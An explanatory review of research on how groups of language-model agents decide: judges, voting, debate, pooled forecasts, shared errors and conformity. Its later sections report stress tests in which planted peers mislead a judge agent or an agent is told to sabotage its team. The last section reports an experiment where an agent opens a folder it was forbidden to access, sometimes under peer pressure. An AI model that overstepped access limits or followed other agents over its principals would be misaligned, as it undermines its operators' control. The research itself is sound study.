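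In *AgentCDM*, Zhao and colleagues compared a single judge, which they call "dictatorial", with six voting rules. The agents answered independently, without discussion, and the judge or voting rule then determined the group's answer. The set-ups came from GEDI, the 2024 study of electoral rules by Zhao, Wang and Peng. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, a single agent averaged 65.9%, the judge 66.0%, and the voting rules between 65.8% and 66.0%. Voting rules such as Borda and instant-runoff can pick different winners from the same ballots, as they did with the payment agents' ballots, but the choice of rule made little difference to average accuracy on these questions.

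The judge's average doesn't show how much results varied between models. On MMLU, Mistral-7B answered 59.4% of questions correctly alone but only 50.9% when it judged its own group's answers, whereas Qwen-2-72B improved from 68.7% to 72.1%. The voting rules changed Mistral-7B's accuracy by less than two points, so a judge can raise or lower accuracy more than a vote can.

Zhao and colleagues then had the judge follow a procedure from intelligence analysis, in which it lists the competing hypotheses, checks each piece of evidence against each of them, and prefers the one with the least evidence against it. That raised the average to 67.9%. A small model that they trained as a judge reached 77.5%, but it had trained on the same kinds of questions and the voters hadn't, so this isn't a fair comparison between judging and voting. When the trained judge assessed answers from Mistral-7B, which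 is right 32.5% of the time on MMLU-Pro, it scored 61.8%, so it was probably working out many of the answers itself.

Comparisons between a judge and a debate have had mixed results. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that when small models graded other systems' answers, the best debate was right 87.0% of the time and the best single grader 89.6%. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026), which covers turning written problems into mathematical optimisation models, favours debate over a judge that chooses between two teams' solutions. Such a judge must fail when both solutions are wrong, whereas a debate may still produce a right one. The judge in Kaesberg's thesis doesn't have this limitation because it writes its own answer.

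A single agent can also step in after the group has decided. Kaesberg and colleagues let an agent accept or replace the group's answer. The agents challenged 99% of irrelevant answers and 75% of deliberately wrong ones planted by the researchers. But when they challenged the group's real answers, their replacements were no better on average, and on StrategyQA and SQuAD 2.0 they made matters worse in about 3% of cases. On StrategyQA, they challenged about 70% of answers when they saw only the answer, and about 10% when they also saw the discussion. If this carries over to emergencies, a lone agent is more useful for catching a glaring mistake than for overruling the group on a close decision.

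### Why debate may add nothing to a vote

Debates among agents usually end in a vote, so the vote may explain their success. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested this by having five agents vote before any discussion and again after two, three or five rounds. On seven test sets with the model Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, a vote without debate 76.9%, and the best form of debate 73.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. They also tried having a central agent read the others' answers and write the group's next response. On average, this method did worse than a single agent working alone.

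The Qwen result depends heavily on one set of simple arithmetic problems, on which the vote scored 99% before the debate and 76% after two rounds. On the other six sets, the two-round debate scored 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. With Llama, the vote leads by about two points even without the arithmetic set. These results show that debate often adds little, but they don't show that voting is always better.

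Choi and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which agents count answers. Each agent assigns a weight to every possible answer, and the chance that it gives a particular answer is that answer's share of the total weight. Suppose there are two possible answers, and an agent starts with a weight of 7 on the right one and 3 on the wrong one, so it is right 70% of the time. In each round it reads the answers of all five agents, including its own, and adds 1 to the weight of an answer each time that answer appears. If all five are right, its chance of being right next time rises to 12/15, or 80%. If all five are wrong, it falls to 7/15, or 47%. But the other agents are also right 70% of the time, so it reads 3.5 right answers on average, and its expected accuracy after the round is

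(7 + 3.5) / (10 + 5) = 70%

Choi and colleagues proved that if an agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it reads, that belief is a martingale, meaning its expected next value always equals its present value. This condition holds when the agents start out identical and all read each other. Individual debates can then raise or lower the belief, but these changes cancel out on average.

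Debate can still make the final vote less accurate, because agents who have read the same answers are more likely to make the same errors. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) points out that debate may change how correlated the agents' answers are even if it doesn't change their expected accuracy. In the example, the five agents' errors are independent before the debate, and a majority is right 83.7% of the time. After one round, each agent is still right 70% of the time, but the majority is right only 82.6% of the time. This falls to 78.0% if the starting weights are 0.7 and 0.3, which make agents much easier to sway.

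The crucial assumption is that agents respond to how many others gave an answer and ignore the reasons, so a correct calculation is no more persuasive than a faulty one. Choi and colleagues showed how much this matters by locking in an agent's answer once it was right. Debate then easily beat voting, but this method requires already knowing the answer. Two practical versions used the majority's answer in place of the correct one. In one, agents that agreed with the majority kept their answers, and in the other, agents sometimes switched to the majority's answer. Both raised the accuracy of two-round debate with Qwen to about 76%, still no better than the 76.9% from voting without debate.

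Later papers mostly accept the theorem and look for ways to avoid its assumptions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected accuracy rises from round to round if agents state how confident they are, give more weight to confident agents, and tend to be more confident when they are right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) argues that training agents to criticise answers well has a similar effect. *When Debate Helps* (2026) uses the martingale as a baseline and reports that real debates can depart from it.

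A theorem by Hu and colleagues seems to show the opposite, that debate can beat a majority vote. The reasoning, as *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* describes it, is that expected accuracy in the next round is higher when at least one answer strongly fits the correct idea behind the problem than when none does. The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about whether agents can recognise a good answer. Recognising one is probably easier for a proof, which agents can check line by line, than for the question of whether strange traffic is an attack.

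### Comparisons at equal cost

A debate among three agents over three rounds produces nine answers, so comparing it with one answer, or even three, gives it an advantage. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared it with a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. They used 23 open models, most of them small, and these are the average accuracies:

| Test set | One agent | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
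|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School maths problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

Debate clearly beat a single agent on three of the four sets, but the vote did about as well on those and better on the common-sense questions. Debate also took 1.6 times as long and processed 3.4 times as much text, because the agents had to reread each other's answers in every round. Teams that mixed different models scored about one point less when they debated than when the same models voted.

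Ferreira and colleagues found that agents corrected wrong answers more often than they abandoned right ones, unlike in the neutral debates the martingale theorem describes. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In a sample of mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed flat through five rounds. Generating the same number of answers independently worked at least as well as debating.

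The researchers also found that long debates can exceed the amount of text a model can process at once, and that the software may not report this. Correcting this fault turned a 1.8-point deficit for debate into a tie. The same fault may explain some of the harm that earlier experiments attributed to long discussions.

Debate does sometimes win on a similar budget. In *MADIAVE* (2025), agents running on GPT-4o inferred unstated features of products from pictures and text. Two agents debating for five rounds beat a vote over ten separate answers. Both methods produced ten answers, but again not necessarily the same amount of text. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) cites several studies in which a single agent matched or beat debate on an equal budget. It also cites controlled comparisons that favour voting over talking, and one study that found the opposite. Debate may be worth the computation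 when one agent is likely to notice something in a picture or document that the others missed.

None of these comparisons used a leading model of 2026. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because the best ones make so few mistakes on standard tests that debate has nothing left to improve. Stronger models might give a different result on harder tests, since they may be better at telling a good argument from a bad one.

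None of these experiments penalized the agents for answering slowly. Kaesberg estimated that voting and judging took about 15 times as long as one reasoned answer from a single agent, and consensus about 5 times as long, though the figures include time spent waiting for the computer. But voting and judging were slow mainly because the agents had to talk for three rounds first. If agents vote without talking, they can all work at once, and the group needs little more time than its slowest member. For the payment service, every round of discussion adds to the losses and, on this evidence, may not make the decision more accurate. An agent that blocks the route alone can reasonably say there was no time for a debate, but it would find it harder to justify not calling a vote.

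## Experiments with polls and expert panels

Most groups in those experiments were copies of one model choosing among fixed answers. A poll can also use models from several companies and ask each for a number, such as the probability that the strange traffic is an attack. A program then combines the numbers, and how it does so matters most when one agent disagrees sharply with the rest.

Suppose six of the payment agents put the probability of an attack at 60%, 60%, 65%, 70%, 70% and 75%, while the seventh puts it at 5%. The service blocks the route if the pooled estimate is at least 60%.

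| Method | Calculation | Pooled estimate | Block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the estimates and divide by seven | 57.9% | No |
| Median | Put the estimates in order and take the middle one | 65% | Yes |
| Weighted mean | As the mean, but the seventh agent counts four times | 42% | No |
| Log-odds mean | Convert each estimate *p* to ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), take the mean and convert it back | 54.6% | No |

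The median is the safest choice if the seventh agent has misread the log, because one wild estimate barely moves it. But if that agent is the only one that has seen the announcement of a shop's sale, its estimate deserves more weight than the median gives it. The log-odds mean gives more weight to estimates near 0% or 100%, which makes sense if agents are only that confident when they have good reason to be. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, notes that some theorists recommend the log-odds mean for forecasters who are independent and well calibrated, meaning that the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Language models may be neither independent nor well calibrated.

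### Panels of models as graders

Developers often use language models to mark the answers of other language models, and in early 2024 the usual grader was OpenAI's GPT-4. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) replaced it with three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Each model marked the answers alone. The study then combined right-or-wrong marks by majority vote and averaged marks on a five-point scale.

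On three sets of factual questions, the panel's agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867, compared with 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830 for GPT-4. Kappa is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The panel also cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4.

Pooling explains only a little of that lead. The best single small model on each set scored 0.749, 0.902 and 0.873, so the panel was barely ahead on two sets and slightly behind on the third. GPT-4 was a poor grader here, apparently because it used outside knowledge when it only had to compare an answer with a reference. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its score on the first set from 0.627 to 0.725.

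The panel did more to reduce favouritism. On one set of questions, each model's marks were highest, compared with human marks, when it graded itself. GPT-4 also ranked another version of GPT-4 second in a group of chatbots, while human voters had placed that version fourth. A mixed panel dilutes this bias because each grader favours a different candidate.

Combining scores from more graders doesn't remove a bias that all of them share. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) describes a jury of three stronger models, which scored more than 10,000 medical judgements because doctors couldn't have marked them all. It reports that the jurors agreed so closely that the median had no clear advantage over the mean, but that they were consistently stricter than panels of human experts. The researchers used 300 human scores to calibrate the jury.

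Some juries accept an answer only if every member approves it. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) tests this rule on database queries written by AI. If each of three judges wrongly passes 10% of faulty queries and their mistakes are independent, the jury passes only 0.1% of them. If the judges all miss the same faults, the jury still passes 10%. The jury also rejects more sound queries than a single judge would. If each judge independently rejects 10% of them, the jury rejects 27%.

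Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measured how much a large panel repeats itself. They gave 32 models three sets of questions about what follows from a short text. For each question they had labels from 100 people, who often disagreed, so the target was the whole distribution of human answers, such as 60% for one label, 30% for another and 10% for a third. They then worked out how many people, picked at random, would match that distribution as closely as the 32 models did. If one person's expected squared error is *J*, the expected error of *m* people is *J*/*m*. A panel with error *E* is therefore worth

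*ν* = *J* / *E*

people. On the first set, *J* was about 0.454 and the panel's error was 0.197, so 32 models were worth 2.3 people. On the other two sets they were worth 3.8 and 3.4. Li and colleagues project that even an unlimited supply of similar models would be worth no more than about four.

This doesn't mean that three people would answer more accurately than 32 models, because a panel that always chose the most popular human label would be excellent at finding the majority view but poor at reproducing the disagreement. But the models' mistakes also overlapped heavily on the simpler task of predicting the most popular label, where the 32 models were worth only about two independent votes.

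Replacing a strong model with a weaker one that makes different mistakes can make a panel slightly more accurate. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two of them. For both panel sizes, and on all four data sets they tried, they found replacements that made the panel's errors more varied and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The models they removed ranked between first and sixth for accuracy, and the replacements between 15th and 32nd. The researchers chose and scored these panels on the same questions, which probably exaggerates the gains.

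### Pooled forecasts

Forecasting is a harder test because nobody knows the answer when the models reply. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, asked 12 models for probabilities on 31 yes-or-no questions from a public tournament, within two days of each question opening. The models' median forecast did better than always answering 50%, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the median forecast of 925 human forecasters. However, 31 questions are too few to detect a modest difference, so the result does not show that the two crowds were equally good.

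The models also shared a bias. Their average forecast was well above 50%, although almost half the events didn't happen. In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human median and let them revise their forecasts. This improved accuracy by 17% to 28%, but simply averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still.

Pooling is still unreliable with newer models. Douven polled 15 of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on questions from a prediction market where people bet play money. He used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. On 94 questions settled after the models' training data ended, the mean forecast scored 0.313 and the median 0.343, both worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time.

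The information available to the models may explain part of the difference from the 2024 result. Schoenegger and colleagues gave their models detailed background, and a few could search the internet. Douven's models got a one-sentence statement and a date, and had to rely on what they had learned in training.

Weighted pooling did better. Douven used 160 earlier questions to fit a weight for each model, and the weighted forecast scored 0.241 on the 94 new ones. The weights were almost unrelated to each model's accuracy, but models whose errors differed from the others' tended to get larger weights. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a high estimate from one of those models lowered the pooled forecast.

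Caution may explain much of that result, although Douven reads it as a clever use of varied errors. The weighted forecast beat the mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, so it must have gained by avoiding a few very bad misses. Douven also found a formula that uses only two models and scored 0.243. It applies the logistic function to the difference between their estimates, so it can never give a probability below 27% or above 73%. A forecaster that is never very confident will always score close to 0.25. Such forecasts would be of little use to a service that has to decide whether to block a route.

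### A referendum without residents

Pooling can also combine preferences, where there may be no correct answer. In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, Yan, Dai and Nie (2025) simulated a referendum on public transport in Chicago. They created 77 GPT-4o agents, one to represent each of the city's community areas. The agents chose among 27 packages, each with a low, medium or high level of sales tax, bus fare and driver fee. They saw the travel times and costs that a transport model predicted for each package and voted without talking to each other.

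The researchers ran the vote with three kinds of ballot. Agents ranked up to five packages for an instant runoff, approved exactly five, or approved as many as they liked. A package with a 1% sales tax, a 75-cent fare and a 50-cent fee per car trip won each time. The seven payment agents' ballots gave different winners under different rules because those agents were deeply split. The GPT-4o agents had similar preferences, so changing the rule was unlikely to change the winner. The comparison also relies on only one round for each kind of ballot.

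Changing the model made more difference than changing the ballot. The GPT-4o agents chose the same package in all ten ranked votes. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents chose it four times and a package that halved the sales tax six times. When the researchers added local data on incomes and travel, the Claude agents never chose the GPT-4o agents' package. Both simulations were of the same Chicago residents, so at least one of the models represented them inaccurately.

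It isn't clear that the 77 separate communities added much either. With the local data, GPT-4o's 77 agents chose their favourite package in eight of ten votes and a version with a higher driver fee in the other two. Agents told to represent an average Chicagoan produced the same split.

Some of the patterns are plausible. GPT-4o agents representing poorer areas tended to oppose higher taxes, and those representing areas with fewer cars tended to favour driver fees. But Yan and colleagues compared the results only with a transport model's recommendations, not with a survey or vote of residents. They started from the observation that such models often recommend policies the public doesn't want, so agreement with one is weak evidence about public opinion.

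The simulation samples GPT-4o's picture of Chicago. It could help planners spot objections before a public meeting or notice that a ballot is confusing. Before using it as a forecast, they would need to check it, area by area, against a real vote held after the model's training ended. Even an accurate forecast wouldn't bind the residents, who neither chose these agents nor voted.

### One model playing several doctors

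An expert panel divides a problem among members with different jobs. The best-known example in medicine is Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which Nori, Daswani and colleagues described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). A single language model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth watches the cost, and the last checks for inconsistencies. They discuss the case and decide whether to question the patient, order a test or commit to a diagnosis.

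The researchers tested the panel on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The panel began each case with a short summary and had to ask another model for any further findings. Running on OpenAI's o3, it was right about 80% of the time, compared with 20% for a group of experienced physicians, and its tests cost about 20% less. A more expensive version that combined several panels was right 85.5% of the time.

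The comparison puts the physicians at a disadvantage because they were generalists who had to work without search engines, reference works or colleagues. In practice they would have looked things up or sent such patients to a specialist. The journal publishes these cases because they are unusual, so the results don't show how the panel would handle common complaints, or how often it would wrongly diagnose a healthy person with a rare disease.

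The panel format added little accuracy. Working alone, o3 was right about 79% of the time, but it spent roughly three times as much on tests as the panel did. Giving one role the job of watching costs seems to have made the model more selective about which tests to order. The five doctors were all the same model, so none of them had medical knowledge that the others lacked.

### Teams that water down their expert's answer

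Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested teams in which one member knew more than the others. The task, which psychologists have long used with people, was to rank 15 items by their importance for survival after a crash landing on the Moon. The researchers gave one of the four agents in a team NASA's reasoning about the items. The agents then discussed the ranking for four rounds and chose the team's answer by majority vote. The team's error is the total number of places by which the items are out of position.

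The informed agent alone had an average error of about 15. Its team's error was 25.1 when nobody knew who the expert was, and 25.4 when the researchers named the expert and told the others to start from its ranking. Recognising the expert was therefore not the main obstacle. Discussion itself didn't cause the gap either, because teams in which all four agents had NASA's reasoning had an error of 16.2. On a similar exercise set at sea, naming the expert again made almost no difference. When agents ranked candidates for student president, naming the expert cut the error from 6.1 to 4.6, still well above the expert's 2.5.

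In one transcript, the expert refused to rank a portable heater higher because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon and their suits controlled temperature. Another agent acknowledged these points but proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more tended to have larger errors, and teams that deferred to the expert more tended to do better. Larger teams also fell further behind their expert. An automated search for better instructions produced one that told agents to copy the expert exactly, which cut the error on the Moon task from 23.2 to 16.8. The expert's own error in that comparison was 13.6.

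These exercises used two small, inexpensive models. Pappu and colleagues also gave teams of four different models, some of them much stronger, 100 questions from each of five standard tests. The table shows the percentage answered correctly.

| Test | Vote without discussion | Team, expert not named | Best single model | Team, expert named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83 | 86 | 86.5 | 86 |
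| GPQA Diamond | 73 | 76 | 78 | 83 |
| SimpleQA | 44 | 51 | 52 | 60 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14 | 28 | 29 | 36 |
| MATH-500 | 61 | 63 | 73.5 | 75 |

The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to 41.1%, looks much worse than the results in this table because it compares the uninformed team with an imaginary expert who is right whenever at least one member is. The same team scored one percentage point below its best real member. On four of the five tests, the uninformed teams came within two points of their best model, so they must often have recognised a good answer. However, they didn't beat that model on any test, and they used far more computation.

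Teams of models that were told which member was the expert beat the best single model on four tests. Nobody could reproduce this in practice, because the researchers named a different expert for each question by checking which models had answered it correctly. Even with that help, the teams sometimes abandoned the right answer during discussion.

In the first two columns, discussion raised the average from 55% to 61%, which qualifies the earlier finding that discussion adds little to a vote. The models here differed widely in ability. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best one scored 29% and the other three scored between 12.5% and 15%. A plain vote let the weaker models outvote the best one, whereas discussion gave it a chance to persuade them. Discussion has much less potential to improve results when the members are all copies of one model.

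### Naming the expert beforehand

Pooling suits a group whose members are about equally good and make different mistakes. When one member is clearly better, the evidence favours following that member. The best single model beat an unweighted vote on all five of those tests, by 3.5 to 15 points. If the group can estimate the weights, the weighted vote described earlier is a compromise between the two.

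An expert agent is easiest to identify by the information it receives. If only one payment agent receives the bank's fraud reports, the company knows before any emergency which agent to follow on fraud. Identifying an expert by its record is harder. In Douven's study, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second of 15 models on the original questions, many of which had been settled before its training data ended. On the 94 newer questions, it fell to ninth, while a small Llama model rose from 14th to sixth. A company should therefore log each agent's estimates before the outcome is known and score them afterwards, separately for each kind of decision. The log must be long, because even 100 decisions leave an agent's true accuracy uncertain.

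Once the company has chosen an expert, its software should use that agent's answer directly, because teams that were told to defer to their expert kept bargaining. But bargaining also seems to limit the harm a compromised agent can do. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the results barely suffered, probably because the other agents diluted its influence just as they diluted the expert's. If the software always uses the expert's answer, an attacker who takes over the expert controls the result. The payment service could follow its fraud specialist by default and let the other six agents overrule it only if all six disagree with it, which takes one quick poll.

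## Experiments on conformity, shared errors and tactical voting

Letting six agents overrule the fraud specialist makes sense only if their votes together carry more information than the specialist's. They may not, because the six may share a mistake, or some may have copied others or voted tactically, choosing an option based on how they expected the others to vote. Researchers have measured shared errors and copying in some detail but have barely begun to measure tactical voting by language models.

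### Models that are wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance with three wrong options. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, which hosts open models, the rate for pairs drawn from 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

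Two models may share wrong answers more often than chance predicts because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026) used a stricter baseline in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question pulls models towards the same wrong answer. Across ten benchmarks, pairs still shared more wrong answers on average than this baseline predicts.

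Counting matching wrong answers doesn't work for a yes-or-no question, such as whether the traffic is an attack, because two agents that are both wrong must have given the same answer. What matters there is whether they are wrong on the same occasions. The correlation between their errors is 0 if one agent's mistakes reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always fail together. If the errors of *n* agents have an average correlation of *ρ*, the group is worth about

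*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent agents. However many agents join, this number can't exceed 1/*ρ*.

Several studies have measured this correlation. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better of two chatbot responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) covers judges that checked product labels for online shops, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts on 568 questions.

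| Study | Group | Error correlation | Worth in independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 developers | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 judge set-ups | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Those 3, 3 Gemini models and 5 small open models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

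At a correlation of 0.56, the six agents that might overrule the fraud specialist would be equivalent to about 1.6 independent agents. The forecasting figure probably overstates the models' shared faults, since every sensible forecaster misses in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. Hossain and colleagues caution that the number of independent agents a group is equivalent to doesn't predict how often its majority will be right.

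Kohli therefore measured that separately. The nine models' majority matched the most popular human answer 72% of the time. Independent models with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. The nine agreed unanimously on 319 of the 1,000 questions and were wrong on 29 of those. Nine independent models would almost never be unanimously wrong. One cause was that the models tended to see contradictions where people saw none. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or using a more elaborate statistical method, recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

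A majority vote can miss the right answer even when somebody in the group knows it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that on 98.4% of legal questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly. The best model was right 90.5% of the time, but the majority was right only 84.3% of the time, because the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

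### Does mixing developers help?

The evidence is mixed on whether choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Kim and colleagues found that, after allowing for characteristics such as accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than other pairs did, by 6.6 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard but only 2.2 points on Helm. Among the strong models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation was almost the same across companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40).

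How accurate the models are may matter more than who made them. On Helm, the regression by Kim and colleagues implies that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average will share wrong answers about 13.5 points more often than an average pair. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.07 between strong models and small open ones, which is why their mixed group of 11 was worth so much more than the three leading models. But adding weaker models adds errors as well as making them more varied. The mixed group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

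A less worrying explanation for why strong models fail together is that the answer key is sometimes wrong. Suppose that 4% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, and that several judges, each scoring 92%, otherwise make independent errors. Nearly all of them would lose marks on those questions for giving the right answer, and their errors would appear to have a correlation of about 0.43. Their correlation with a weak judge that scores 66% would be only about 0.09. Both numbers are close to what Hossain and colleagues measured. They found that errors in the answer key had little effect, but they checked this only for the ten small judges in their main test, which make so many mistakes of their own that a few errors in the key hardly change the results. The experiment doesn't establish why strong models fail together, and errors in the answer key are unlikely to be the whole cause.

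How differently two models behave may be a better guide to pairing them than who developed them. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that adding an auditor from another model family didn't make errors less similar. The gains came from pairing a model that was reluctant to give a verdict with one that was more decisive.

Tieman and Markou looked for such differences in models' ordinary writing. They compressed pairs of responses to the same open-ended prompts, since two texts compress better together when they share patterns. They then removed the part of the result that came only from which characters each model used. Agreement on wrong answers, on a scale from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the maximum), fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. Whether two models' responses had similar meanings made almost no difference. The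 researchers haven't yet tested whether groups chosen this way vote more accurately.

Different models' answers also vary little when there is no single right answer. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) reports that when a panel of sixteen models from ten families interpreted clinical material, their answers had the diversity of fewer than two independent contributors. A company that asks such a panel for several readings of a confusing situation may get the same reading in different words.

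### How strongly agents follow a majority

Agents can share errors without communicating, but they can conform only if they see what the others chose. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia isolated conformity from other influences in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). Half the agents started with one meaningless option, "k", and half with another, "z". A program repeatedly picked one agent at random, showed it every other agent's current choice and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and nobody told them to agree.

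If *N*₊ agents support the first option and *N*₋ the second, the state of a group of *N* is

*m* = (*N*₊ − *N*₋) / *N*

which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the group is evenly split. For nearly every model, the probability that an agent chose the first option closely followed

*P*(*m*) = ½ [tanh(*βm*) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that also runs from −1 to 1. The number *β* is the majority force. If it is 0, agents choose by coin toss. Suppose 50 agents are split 30 to 20, so *m* is 0.2. With a majority force of 1, the next agent joins the larger side 60% of the time. With a force of 3, it does so 77% of the time, and each agent that joins makes the larger side more attractive to the next.

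Physicists use the same formula for atoms lining up in a magnet, and it can be used to calculate when a group will reach full agreement. The group agrees quickly if the majority force is above roughly ½ ln *N*, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Larger groups need a stronger force, but for most models it weakened as the group grew. The force fell below the required level at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and about 80 for GPT-4o. Beyond these sizes, the expected time to full agreement grows exponentially, so in practice the group stays divided. GPT-4 Turbo's limit was about 1,000 agents, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement at 1,000, the largest group tested.

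These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the more capable ones generally had higher limits. A group of seven payment agents would be far below all of these limits, so the agents are more likely to agree too easily than to stay split.

The wording of a ballot can also affect how agents vote. The researchers named the options "k" and "z" because agents preferred "yes" to "no" so strongly that randomly swapping the names between the options didn't remove the effect. If the payment service asks its agents "Should we block the route?", it may get more support for blocking than if it asks "Should we keep the route open?" Lettered options in a random order would be safer.

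A few stubborn agents can exploit this tendency to follow the majority. Suppose everyone in a very large group supports z, and then some agents switch permanently to k. With a majority force of 2, the formula implies that the rest will follow once the stubborn agents make up about 16% of the group. With a force of 3, it takes about 24%, because the others follow the existing majority more strongly. The stubborn agents could be hacked or could be the only ones that have noticed an attack.

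Real agents have memories and reasons, so these percentages are only illustrations. But *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, also mentions evidence that minorities can influence what AI agents decide together. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) cites evidence that groups of tens of agents can develop social conventions, which are arbitrary choices that last because each agent expects the others to keep making them. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that agents that behave well individually can settle into harmful group behaviour purely through conformity, and that removing the original cause doesn't simply reverse the change.

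### A judge surrounded by wrong answers

Following the majority is reasonable when the options are k and z, because agents have nothing else to go on. Conformity is more worrying when they could have worked out the right answer. Ko, Shin and colleagues used questions with definite answers in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026). They note that earlier work on conformity, including a 2025 study by Ashery and colleagues, concentrated on subjective questions, where agents tended to adopt the group's view or norms.

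In their set-up, a representative agent reads the answers and reasons of five peers and then decides alone, so it is a judge in the sense used earlier. The researchers secretly told from zero to five of the peers to argue for a wrong answer. The questions covered academic subjects, social stereotypes and the choice of software tools. All six agents ran on the same model in each test, and the researchers tested several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

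Most representatives withstood one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy fell sharply when there were three. With five, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. A reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, was similarly vulnerable. If three of the five peers back the same wrong answer, a plain vote among them also fails. The judge could then have protected the group by solving the problem itself, but it mostly sided with the majority.

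Evidence in the question gave the representative some protection against misleading peers. On questions about stereotypes that lacked the information needed for an answer, the representative resisted a misleading minority but gave way quickly to a majority. When the text contained the answer, accuracy started to fall with the first misleading peer, but more slowly.

Accuracy also fell when a single misleading peer wrote at greater length, and when the misleading peers ran on a more capable model. In several tasks, representatives running on Alibaba's Qwen models were misled more by a mid-sized Qwen than by GPT-4o, so agents may find arguments from their own model family especially convincing. That is another reason not to build all seven payment agents on one family.

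The test is harsher than ordinary group work, where nobody orders the agents to mislead each other. But the same pattern could arise by accident if three agents made the same mistake and confidently defended it. A company could reduce the risk by having the judge record its own answer before it reads the others, and by sending the case to a person if the judge then changes its answer.

### Teammates that break a rule

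Conformity can affect what agents do as well as what they answer. In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Viljami Laurmaa, an engineer at Check Point, describes an experiment run by the company, which sells security software for AI agents. An agent in a finance team had to write a report that required a file from a folder it wasn't allowed to open. The right response was to report the problem and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read a message board with updates from ten teammates, all scripted by the researchers. The researchers adjusted the scenario so that the agent would break the rule about half the time, and ran each version hundreds of times.

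The agent broke the rule less often when teammates pressed it to. With no pressure, it opened the folder in 33% of runs. The rate fell to 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied, to 9% when they argued that a brief look would do less harm than the delay, and to 17% when a teammate asked the agent to return a favour.

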